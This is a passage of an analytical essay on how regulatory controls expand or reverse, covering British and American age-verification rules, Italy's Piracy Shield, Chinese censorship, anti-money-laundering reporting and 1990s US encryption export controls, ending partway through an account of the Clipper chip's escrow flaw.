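The day after the survey appeared, Ofcom reported that 32 services had completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). All ten of the most popular pornography sites had checks by June 2026, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British visitors. But the number of top 100 sites with checks had been falling since January, as sites without them became more popular.

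Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8 percent visited a pornography site, and half of those went only to sites with age checks. About 87 percent of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they reached a check. But 47 percent of the sites the children visited had no checks. Five children took part both before and after the duties began and visited pornography sites both times. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites in total, including a 14-year-old boy who went from one site to 25.

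Five children are far too few to estimate the displacement rate. The website traffic data cover more people but can miss British visitors who use a VPN. Among 58 pornography sites, daily visitors fell sharply at those that had introduced checks in July 2025. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. Some of the missing visitors had moved to other sites, others had cut down, and others may have started using a VPN.

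Ofcom concluded that checks work on the sites that use them properly but do not yet work across the sector. It had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those had then added checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. This is a respectable record, but Ofcom's traffic data cover roughly 21,000 adult sites, so users have many other sites to move to.

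So Ofcom began to consider other companies. In its panel, 62 percent of the children who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search engine at least once. A third of first-page Google results for general pornographic searches led to unprotected sites, as did more than half on Bing. Ofcom argued that protection needed a "system-wide effort" and asked what part search engines, operating systems and app stores should play. It plans to report on app stores by January 2027. If Parliament turns these suggestions into duties, they will meet the cause test for a ratchet, because displacement will have caused a broader control.

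FIPR (2026), a response from a British information policy research foundation, argues that many technical approaches to age checking do little to reduce the dangers children face, or increase them. The Online Safety Act's effect on social media has been unimpressive so far. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's duties began, and asked witnesses whether the Act could still achieve its original aims (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

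By then the government had already announced a much broader measure. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media* in June, the technology secretary set out a ban on social media for under-16s, due to take effect in spring 2027. The ban easily meets the growth test, but it is doubtful that evasion caused it. The government mainly cited addictive design and contact with strangers, and reported that nine in ten parents supported a ban.

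However, the ban may lead to more evasion than the pornography rules did, because far more children want social media. It also needs a different kind of check. A credit card is good evidence that its holder is an adult, since British issuers do not lend to under-18s, but it can't help a 16-year-old who is entitled to an account. Eight in ten of the current and former pornography users in Ofcom's survey also said they would be uncomfortable proving their age with one. The government therefore asked Ofcom to assess rapidly, by October, how services could tell whether somebody is over 16. In TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act*, VPN companies said that repeating the same approach would backfire. They have an obvious commercial interest, but if teenagers do turn to VPNs in large numbers next spring, DSIT will be expected to keep its promise to reconsider.

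### American laws and the same migration

More than 20 American states have passed laws that require pornography sites to check ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied what people searched for on Google after such laws passed. They registered their methods in advance so that they could not choose an analysis for its results. They compared each state that passed a law with a weighted average of states that had not, with weights chosen to match the state's earlier search patterns.

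Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs by about 24 percent. Each percentage has a different baseline, so we can't subtract one from another, and searches don't measure visits directly. But Ofcom cites two 2026 studies that used other data and also found users moving to sites without checks.

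In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law for pornography sites by six votes to three. The majority held that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so the state did not have to prove that it had chosen the least restrictive means. The three dissenters would have required that proof. The challengers had objected that the law left out search engines and social media, where children can also find pornography, but the majority held that a state may deal with one part of a problem at a time. In 2004 the Court had ruled against a federal law partly because it could not reach foreign sites, while filters on a family's computer could block them. After *Paxton*, gaps in an age-check law are less useful to people trying to overturn it, though legislators can still cite them as a reason to extend it.

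Companies that lose visitors have made that argument too. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has complained for years that checks on individual sites send people to rivals that ignore the law, and it wants phones and computers to do the checking instead. In February 2026 it stopped accepting new British users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also campaigned for age checks in app stores, which would spare it much of the responsibility.

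Some US states have begun to put age controls in app stores and operating systems. In 2025 Utah passed the first law requiring app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas passed a similar law, but a federal judge blocked it that December, shortly before it was due to take effect. California passed a milder law that starts in 2027. Whoever sets up a device will enter the user's age, and the operating system will share an age bracket with apps.

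Moving the check to the device extends the control to everyone who buys a phone, including people who never visit a pornography site. But a device-level check could be less intrusive than all the site-level checks together, provided that it replaced them. California's version requires no identity document, and one signal from a phone might replace dozens of separate face scans. A child could still borrow an older person's device, and most existing computers would need new software.

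Britain is also moving towards controls on devices, but to prevent grooming and blackmail rather than in response to children dodging age checks. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law that would make major technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). Apple and Google had offered changes after a three-month challenge from ministers, but Nandy judged the changes insufficient. She said the government would reconsider the need for legislation if companies put adequate technology in place while it was drafting the bill.

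### From internet providers to everyone else: Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's government has followed evaders from one intermediary to the next. Since February 2024, the communications regulator, AGCOM, has run Piracy Shield, a system for blocking illegal streams of live sport, chiefly football. Rights holders submit the addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, without a judge reviewing the request first.

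Viewers could get around the blocks by using a VPN or a different DNS service, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. In October 2024 the Italian parliament amended the law to explicitly cover VPN and public DNS providers, wherever in the world they operate. It also allowed the blocking of numerical addresses used mainly for piracy, where previously they had to be used only for piracy. Because thousands of unrelated sites can share one address, this made wrongful blocks more likely. That same month Piracy Shield cut Italian users off from part of Google Drive for several hours.

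In January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of more than €14 million against Cloudflare, an American internet company that had refused to block sites through its public DNS service. Cloudflare objected that Italy was trying to control what people outside the country could reach, and said it would contest the fine.

Piracy Shield meets the cause test and the growth test more clearly than anything in Britain. In under a year, the duty to block spread from Italian internet providers to companies that only help traffic reach its destination, and the standard for blocking became looser. Whether it meets the reversal test will depend partly on the courts. The outcome may differ from Britain's because DSIT asked who else used VPNs and decided that the harm to them was too great, whereas in Italy football's rights holders request the blocks and suffer almost none of the harm when a block hits the wrong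 site.

### A leaky wall that lasted

China's internet censorship is much more severe than any of these controls, but it has remained porous for more than two decades. The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why in *Censored* (2018). Most people who run into censorship in China find that a page loads slowly or not at all, and they read something else. They are not frightened or punished. Roberts calls the small amount of extra time and effort friction. It works because most people are not determined to find particular information and have plenty of other things to look at.

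Determined users in China can usually reach a blocked site with a VPN, but only a small minority of the city residents in Roberts's survey did so. Chen and Yang's field experiment, *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, and nearly half never used it. Roberts argues that the gaps in blocking help the government, because academics and business people who need foreign websites can reach them and so have less reason to complain.

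Sudden blocks can push people to evade controls. Hobbs and Roberts found that when China cut off Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, many users installed a VPN for the first time, then used it to reach other forbidden sites, such as Twitter. People will put up with restrictions they are used to, but they will make an effort to keep something they already have. Britain's under-16 ban may well prompt similar evasion, because it will take away accounts that many children use every day.

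In 2017 China tightened its licensing of VPNs, and Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store. But the government has not tried to eliminate evasion, and it doesn't have to face voters who are angry about a law that people ignore, so the enforcement-need slope is much weaker there.

Most visits by the children in Ofcom's panel ended within 30 seconds, much as Roberts would expect. A government that aimed only to make pornography harder for children to find could count those short visits as a success and leave the rule alone. But Nandy recalled the British government's ambition to make it "impossible for children to take, share, or view nudity online", and by that standard the controls fail whenever a child gets past them.

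## How a control grows without a measure of success: anti-money-laundering rules

Anti-money-laundering rules have spread across the world without any measure of success comparable to counting the children who get past an age check. Money laundering means disguising the source of criminal money so that its owner can spend or invest it openly. To prevent it, governments require banks and many other firms to identify their customers, keep records and report certain transactions. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so nobody can tell whether a new rule has reduced it. Judge and Kashyap, in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the history of these rules in the United States "a largely one-way ratchet".

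### From bank records to antiquities

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records of customers' accounts and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress had heard that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get around American law. Bankers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in split decisions. Congress had left most of the detail to the Treasury, so officials could later widen or narrow many of the rules without another vote.

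Criminals learned to split large deposits into sums just below $10,000, a practice known as structuring or "smurfing". In 1986 Congress outlawed structuring and made money laundering a separate crime. The ban on structuring clearly meets the cause test, because Congress passed it in response to evasion of the first rule. The laundering offense had more to do with the campaign against drugs, since Congress hoped to fight the drug trade by going after its profits.

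The duty to "know your customer" (KYC) has a separate origin. The phrase came from stockbroking, where it meant learning enough about clients to handle their accounts properly. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, issued principles that asked banks to watch for customers who might be criminals. A year later the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). According to Halliday, Levi and Reuter's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019), negotiating a United Nations drugs treaty had convinced the United States that treaties were too slow for this work. FATF published its first recommendations in 1990. They are not binding under international law, but FATF rates each country's compliance, and the threat of its blacklist can make foreign borrowing and banking more expensive. Governments have since taken up KYC in other fields, including the sale of AI chips and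 access to AI models.

As banks looked harder at their customers, dirty money moved to money-transfer shops and similar businesses, much as British visitors moved to pornography sites without checks. Congress extended and standardised the rules for these businesses in 1994. In 1996 banks began to file suspicious activity reports (SARs). The fixed cash limit had shown criminals exactly what to avoid, so regulators added a report that depends on the bank's judgement. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, notes that regulators deliberately left the meaning of "suspicious" vague, to keep launderers guessing and make banks keep learning. The rules now covered more businesses, and they required banks to form opinions about their customers as well as count their cash.

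In 1998, regulators proposed a rule named "Know Your Customer", but withdrew it after the public sent in more than 200,000 comments, nearly all hostile. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required customer checks in the USA PATRIOT Act, and banks that had fought the idea for years put up little resistance. Lawmakers cited as a failure the fact that the hijackers had moved money through American banks. Halliday and colleagues doubt that any monitoring would have detected this, since the plot needed $500,000 or less. This step fits Higgs's account of crises better than the idea that partly effective controls lead to stricter ones.

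FATF widened its recommendations in 2003 to cover lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones, on the grounds that criminals used them to get round the banks. When researchers checked 29 rich countries at the end of FATF's third round of assessments, in about 2012, none fully complied with the recommendation on regulating these businesses and 13 did not comply at all. FATF criticised the United States in 2016 for placing too few duties on lawyers and estate agents, among others. American lawyers had the skill and the motive to resist the rules and have mostly stayed outside the system, so the expansion stalled for years.

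In 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, announced that the existing rules applied to businesses dealing in virtual currencies. Few seem to have complied until prosecutors and sanctions officials began to pursue them. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak of more than 11 million documents from a law firm, showed how often people hide behind shell companies. A month later the Treasury issued a rule requiring banks to identify the people who own their corporate customers, although it had been working on the rule since 2012. A law passed at the start of 2021 required companies themselves to report their owners to a government register and extended the anti-money-laundering rules to dealers in antiquities.

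Europe has expanded its rules after scandals at its banks. In the largest, tens of billions of euros passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's biggest bank. Policymakers partly blamed the scandals on weak international coordination. According to the Council of the EU, a new authority in Frankfurt will coordinate national supervisors and supervise some firms directly. In *Response to money laundering scandal* (2020), Ronald Pol compared the policymakers' diagnosis with FATF's own ratings and found that they did not match.

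### Why banks report too much

Takáts's model starts from the fact that the government fines banks for failing to report transfers that later prove to be laundering, but not for reporting honest customers. A bank once reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

In the model, a transfer is dirty with probability α. A bank that monitors the transfer sees either an alarming or a reassuring signal, which is right with probability δ. The chance that the transfer is dirty is then:

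- after an alarming signal: αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))
- after a reassuring signal: α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are dirty and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal marks 1,080 transfers as suspicious, of which 90, or 8.3 percent, are dirty. Of the other 8,920, ten are dirty, or about 0.1 percent.

The bank gains by filing a report whenever

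chance the transfer is dirty × chance that investigators find out × fine > cost of filing

If filing costs $50 and investigators uncover one in ten of the dirty transfers that the bank doesn't report, the size of the fine decides what the government receives:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Reports | Dirty transfers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
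| $6,000 to about $446,000 | Alarming transfers only | 1,080 | 90 (8.3%) |
| Above about $446,000 | Every transfer | 10,000 | 100 (1%) |

Investigators with time for 120 transfers would find about ten dirty ones if the bank reported only the alarming ones. If it reported everything, they would find about one, the same as if they had picked transfers at random. The very high fine has produced more reports and destroyed the information in them. (Takáts's full version also lets investigators adjust their effort to the reports they receive, and makes the bank pay for monitoring.)

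Takáts recommends lower fines, or a small fee for each report to discourage banks from filing trivial ones. Counterintuitively, the model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When laundering does more harm, the government should investigate more, which makes a missed case more likely to come to light. Keeping the fine the same would then push banks to report everything.

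As evidence, Takáts points out that in the decade to 2006, American fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered held steady. These figures fit the model but don't prove it, because the estimates are poor and prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001.

Better and more encouraging evidence comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This counts against the idea that any extra pressure makes banks file needless reports. But Takáts also thinks that some pressure is useful, and an inspection is a much milder threat than a fine of hundreds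 of millions of dollars.

Assessors can put the same pressure on whole countries. In one round of evaluations, FATF found that Danish firms filed far fewer reports than firms elsewhere. It acknowledged that raw totals were a poor basis for comparison but still treated the low number as a shortcoming.

American institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1996 and 1.7 million in 2014. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than 4.1 million for 2025, up 8 percent in a year. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of them. FinCEN's annual reports count on a different basis and give higher totals. They show 4.7 million SARs in the 2024 fiscal year, almost 13,000 a day, along with 20.5 million cash reports. SARs rose to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*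 (2026).

Judge and Kashyap say it is hard to tell how much of the rise in reports comes from defensive filing and how much from more fraud or better detection software. It would help to know what share of the reports investigators ever use, but the law restricts what agencies may disclose about how they use them.

### A limit that tightens by itself

The $10,000 limit for cash reports has never changed. American consumer prices have risen about eightfold since the reporting rules took effect in 1972, so an equivalent limit today would be about $80,000. The rules originally covered only sums large enough to buy several new cars, but they now apply to someone who deposits the cash from selling one used car.

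Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, makes the same calculation for the rule that banks must record and pass on the identities of people who send $3,000 or more. That limit dates from 1995 and is now worth $1,359 in 1995 money.

Inflation has widened both rules without a vote, a scandal or a decision to widen them. The Treasury could have raised the cash limit at any time but didn't. This growth fails the cause test for a ratchet because it didn't depend on evasion, but it may be the most dependable kind of growth because nobody has to defend it. A change that takes fifty years is also easy to overlook.

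The number of cash reports has nevertheless stopped growing. FinCEN received 20.6 million in fiscal 2022 and 20.5 million in fiscal 2024, even though inflation kept lowering the real value of the reporting limit. Americans probably make fewer large cash payments than they used to, which would offset that decline. People who still deal in cash, such as restaurant owners and market traders, bear more of the burden than bank customers who pay by card.

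### One dollar in a thousand

The figure critics quote most is Pol's estimate, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind it. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

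Pol uses a simple cost-benefit analysis that compares recovered money with criminal income and compliance spending. Pol admits that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings can't be definitive. The $3 trillion estimate of criminal income is the weakest number, because no one has a sound way to measure that income. But the conclusion about seizures doesn't depend much on the estimate, since authorities would still intercept just 0.3 percent if criminals made only $1 trillion. Earlier estimates of the interception rate were also low. The United Nations put it at 0.2 percent worldwide in 2011, and Europol, the EU's police agency, put it at 1.1 percent in Europe in 2016.

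The comparison with compliance costs is less reliable. Some of the $300 billion probably pays for checks that banks would make anyway to protect themselves from fraud. More importantly, the calculation leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred all laundering would seize nothing, so by this measure it would look like a complete failure.

If each dollar of criminal income does about a dollar of harm, then by Pol's figures the rules would need to deter enough crime to cut that income by about a tenth to cover their cost. That is a large effect, though a smaller one would be enough for crimes such as people trafficking, where the harm far exceeds the profit.

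The best argument that the rules have some deterrent effect is that avoiding banks is expensive. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) uses a study of six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia, typically in packages of €300,000. Brokers had to change small notes into €500 notes, pay couriers and adapt suitcases. The study put the full cost at 10 to 15 percent of the money, compared with perhaps half a percent for a bank transfer. The blog calls the difference a tax on traffickers.

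Commenters on the blog objected that six smuggling rings can't show what most traffickers do, and pointed out that the study itself called its explanation for the choice of cash speculative. One also noted that the fees went to other criminals. The fees still make drug dealing less profitable, but they do little to shrink organised crime as a whole.

Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter's recent review of the research, summarised in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. There is some evidence that it moves from place to place. The economist Alessandro Peri and colleagues studied how international rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold in another (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

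People draw different lessons from the low seizure rate. Pol thinks that the basic design is at fault and that governments keep "fixing" the same perceived problems. Marginal Revolution argues for scrapping the laws. World Finance's *Europe's dirty money problem* cites an estimate that police confiscate only 2 percent of organised crime's assets a year, and presents the EU's new authority as the response. Without a measure of deterrence, none of them can show that the others are wrong.

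### Why so few people measure it

Part of the problem is that the rules have too many purposes. FATF began with drug money, then added the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Halliday and colleagues list official aims that include financial stability, tax collection and the rule of law, and find no account of how the rules would achieve them or what to do when the aims conflict. With so many aims, a government can always point to one that a new rule might serve.

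Assessors traditionally checked whether a country had passed the laws, set up the agencies and issued the regulations, not whether these reduced crime. FATF made no serious attempt to assess effectiveness until its 2013 method. Pol argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that even this method labels activities as outcomes, so a country can do well by being busy. In such a system, a bad rating leads a country to pass more laws, which improve its rating whether or not crime falls.

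Almost no one with the means to evaluate anti-money-laundering rules has tried. Halliday and colleagues note that the IMF, the World Bank and the big treasuries have large research departments but have made no substantial effort to do so. Ferwerda (2018) surveyed the costs and benefits of the rules and found that analyses comparing the two were extremely rare. Judge and Kashyap add that FATF's assessors are often officials who work in the system themselves and may not be inclined to ask whether it should exist.

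### What investigators get from the records

Defenders of the rules can answer that catching criminals is a better test than seizing money. In a survey of more than 5,000 staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, the US Government Accountability Office found that most had used the reports to start or assist new investigations between 2015 and 2018, and 72 percent had used them in existing investigations.

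According to the IRS, the US tax agency, almost 89 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had at least one report about the main subject, and 11.7 percent began with a report. Its investigators searched the reports more than 3.9 million times that year.

The 89 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Banks and businesses file over 20 million cash reports a year, so many people who handle a lot of money will have one on file whether or not it helped anyone. The 11.7 percent figure is better evidence, because those cases might not exist without the reports. But the division opens only two or three thousand investigations a year, so 11.7 percent is a few hundred cases from one agency. Other agencies use the same database, though, and a single case can be large.

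Nazzari and Reuter accept that the reports help to build cases against criminal enterprises, though they find no deterrent effect. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the rules are clearly better than nothing. Neither conclusion settles whether investigators need 4.8 million SARs a year or would do as well with half a million good ones. Based on Takáts's model, they might do better with fewer reports.

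### Who gains and who pays

Consultants and software companies have built an industry on compliance. Large fines helped it grow, such as the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012 for breaching money-laundering and sanctions rules. LexisNexis Risk Solutions publishes one of the most widely quoted estimates of compliance costs, $274 billion worldwide in 2022, but it also sells compliance products and so has an interest in showing how much banks spend without them.

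Big banks may gain as well, since they can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers. *Diffusion of the Unproven* (Looney, 2012), a master's thesis, argues that private firms have used the rules to strengthen their position and keep smaller competitors out. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the banks' long fight against customer checks. Compliance firms have a clearer interest in expansion, because every new duty creates customers for them. It is much easier to show that these firms profit from each expansion than that they caused any of them.

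Many of the people these rules harm are customers whom banks turn away. A bank risks a fine if it keeps a suspicious customer but loses only a little business if it drops an honest one. The same incentive leads banks to file so many suspicious activity reports (SARs). Around 2012, banks in Britain, the United States and Australia closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, because that was cheaper than working out which ones to trust. Somalis abroad were sending home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in humanitarian aid. Some of the money then moved to informal brokers, where the authorities could see less of it.

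Judge and Kashyap also describe research by Tino Cuéllar, then a law professor, which found that prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to minor drug offences. The added charges lengthened the sentences of low-level offenders, although Congress had bankers and cartel bosses in mind.

### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently begun to loosen its rules. The Treasury suspended the ownership register for American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not name American owners. The Treasury also announced, in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), that it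 would delete the information Americans had already filed.

That October FinCEN also abandoned a proposed rule on "mixers", services that obscure the trail of a cryptocurrency payment, and a 2020 proposal on wallets that people control themselves. It cited the administration's deregulatory agenda (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew another 2020 plan, which would have cut the $3,000 limit to $250 for cross-border transfers (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). A week later FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to recheck a company's owners each time the company opens an account (EconoTimes, 2026, *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*).

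The cash limit may finally rise too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the department was working to raise the limits for both cash and suspicious activity reports, and might consider how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether FinCEN's wider overhaul will make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

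Much of this is less of a retreat than it sounds. The mixer, wallet and $250 plans had never taken effect, so dropping them stopped an expansion but removed no existing rules. The change to ownership checks mostly writes existing relief into the rules. In the same month that Bessent spoke of higher limits, FinCEN was requiring some money businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000, as Blankenship (2026) reported in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. That threshold is about $125 in 1972 money.

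The ownership register is the real exception, and it fails the reversal test for a ratchet because loosening it was far easier than creating it. Congress created the register in a defence bill that it passed over a presidential veto, while the Treasury greatly weakened it with a regulation. Evidence played as little part in this reversal as in the growth of the rules. Companies had begun filing only in January 2024, so investigators had barely had time to find out whether the register was useful. The law is still in force, so a later administration could restore the filing duty, but it would have to collect the deleted records again from millions of companies.

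## How escalation was reversed: encryption export controls

The recent loosening of American money-laundering rules may not last. A generation earlier, the United States gave up most of its limits on encryption exports after years of trying to extend them.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law listed it as a munition. Anyone selling an encryption product abroad needed a State Department licence, though Americans could use whatever they liked at home. Officials knew that strong encryption would eventually spread. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered, they wanted to delay its spread so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep reading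 foreign messages. Officials also learned from the licence applications what companies were developing.

### Keys of 40, 56 and 128 bits

A digital key is a string of bits, each either one or zero. Someone without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analytical reason for choosing 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit soon looked very low. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break the 40-bit encryption on an order sent to Netscape's online shop in eight days. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched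 that time with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, a 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours.

Within the United States, banks and businesses widely used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. The table shows how long two machines would take to try every key. The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, and the machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built in 1998 tested about 90 billion.

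| Key length | Possible keys | Student's computer, 1996 | EFF's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average an attacker finds the key in half the time a full search would take. The 16 extra bits in DES multiply the work by 65,536, which put the search beyond the student but within reach of a small organisation with $250,000 to spend. At 128 bits, a machine a million times faster than EFF's would still need about 120 trillion years for a full search.

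### From the border to the home market

Software is hard to stop at a border. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread around the world. Customs officials investigated him for illegal export until 1996, when prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 products from 35 foreign countries.

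The National Research Council concluded that the control had slowed the use of encryption abroad, even though these counts make it look useless. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, and few foreign firms built encryption into the kind of software that people already used. Anyone could get PGP, but most people found it too difficult to use. The council added that few Americans used encryption either, so some of the delay abroad probably came from lack of interest.

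The export limit also weakened security inside the United States. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a program, so they sold the weak one to everybody. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin 1996) observed that export control probably slowed the spread of encryption at home, even though no law restricted its use there. The slower spread suited the FBI, which wanted its wiretaps to keep working.

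In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would buy it and persuaded AT&T to use a chip designed by the NSA instead. The White House announced this "Clipper chip" in April 1993. Its keys had 80 bits, so it offered far better protection than DES against everyone except the government, which would keep a copy of each chip's key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of the copy and release it to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

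At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum that let the receiving chip check the block. An investigator who had recorded the call could use the serial number to request the two halves of the chip's key, then use them to decrypt the key for the call.

Clipper was voluntary, though the government planned to buy enough devices to make it the standard. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan supported it. The obvious objection was that criminals would not choose a product that let the police decrypt their communications.

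Officials knew of this problem before they announced the chip. In February 1993 the FBI's director sent the White House a briefing by the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department (Sessions 1993, his covering letter with the briefing text). The officials wrote that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and that this required legislation. The privacy group EPIC obtained the papers under freedom of information law and published them in 1995. In public, the Clinton administration said it would not ban any kind of encryption within the United States.

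Gaps in the export limit led to a proposal for a domestic control. The limit did not cover strong products that Americans made for one another, foreign programs that they imported or software that they downloaded. A voluntary escrow scheme left the same gaps. Only a rule covering every product sold in the country could close them. But the National Research Council thought even a ban on encryption without escrow would be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt their data before passing it through an approved device.

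The administration first tried to get the same result by bargaining. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow in which private firms would hold the spare keys. Licences would last six months at a time so that officials could check each company's progress. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that eleven companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and that it grew to more than fifty. It isn't clear how many of them intended to develop it. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and had joined the alliance, wrote a year later that the proposal was like handing the government everybody's keys.

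In September 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director since 1993, told a Senate subcommittee that American manufacturers should have to build key recovery into their products, and that imports should have to include it too. Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change in policy. But the House Intelligence Committee adopted the idea that month while considering the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, a bill its sponsors had written to loosen export controls. In a closed session, the committee rewrote the bill to ban products that did not give the police "immediate access to plaintext", as Davidson reported for a civil liberties group the same day in *House Committee Passes Domestic Controls*.

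The rewritten bill would have easily met the growth test for a ratchet. It would have extended control from exporters to everyone in the country who made or sold encryption, and from limiting the strength of encryption to guaranteeing access to the encrypted data. It is less clear whether the bill would have met the cause test. The failings of the export limit and of Clipper gave the FBI part of its argument, but the FBI's main aim was to protect wiretaps, and it had wanted to prohibit some kinds of encryption since at least 1992.

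Less than two weeks later, the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16 (Davidson (1997), in *Oxley/Manton defeated 35-16*). One member used a letter of concern from Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who had defended Clipper in public. The enforcement-need slope did not operate here because most opponents of the encryption rules thought strict enforcement was the worst outcome, so the leak didn't turn them into supporters.

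### Why the government gave way

The administration retreated in two stages. By early 1998 it had stopped seeking domestic controls, and that September it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any plan for key recovery. A year later it announced that it would end most remaining limits. The rule that followed in January 2000 let companies sell encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals in most countries, usually after a single technical review. Some limits remained on sales to foreign governments, and the rule did not permit sales to embargoed countries. Historians and participants disagree about what caused the retreat.

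One possible cause of the reversal is a flaw in Clipper. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a card from the same family of products. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the receiving chip could verify the block containing the escrowed key only by its checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could send random blocks to a chip until one passed. The user would still get the full strength of Clipper's encryption, but the block would be useless to investigators. The search took about 40 minutes on Blaze's card, which was tolerable for an email but not for a telephone call.

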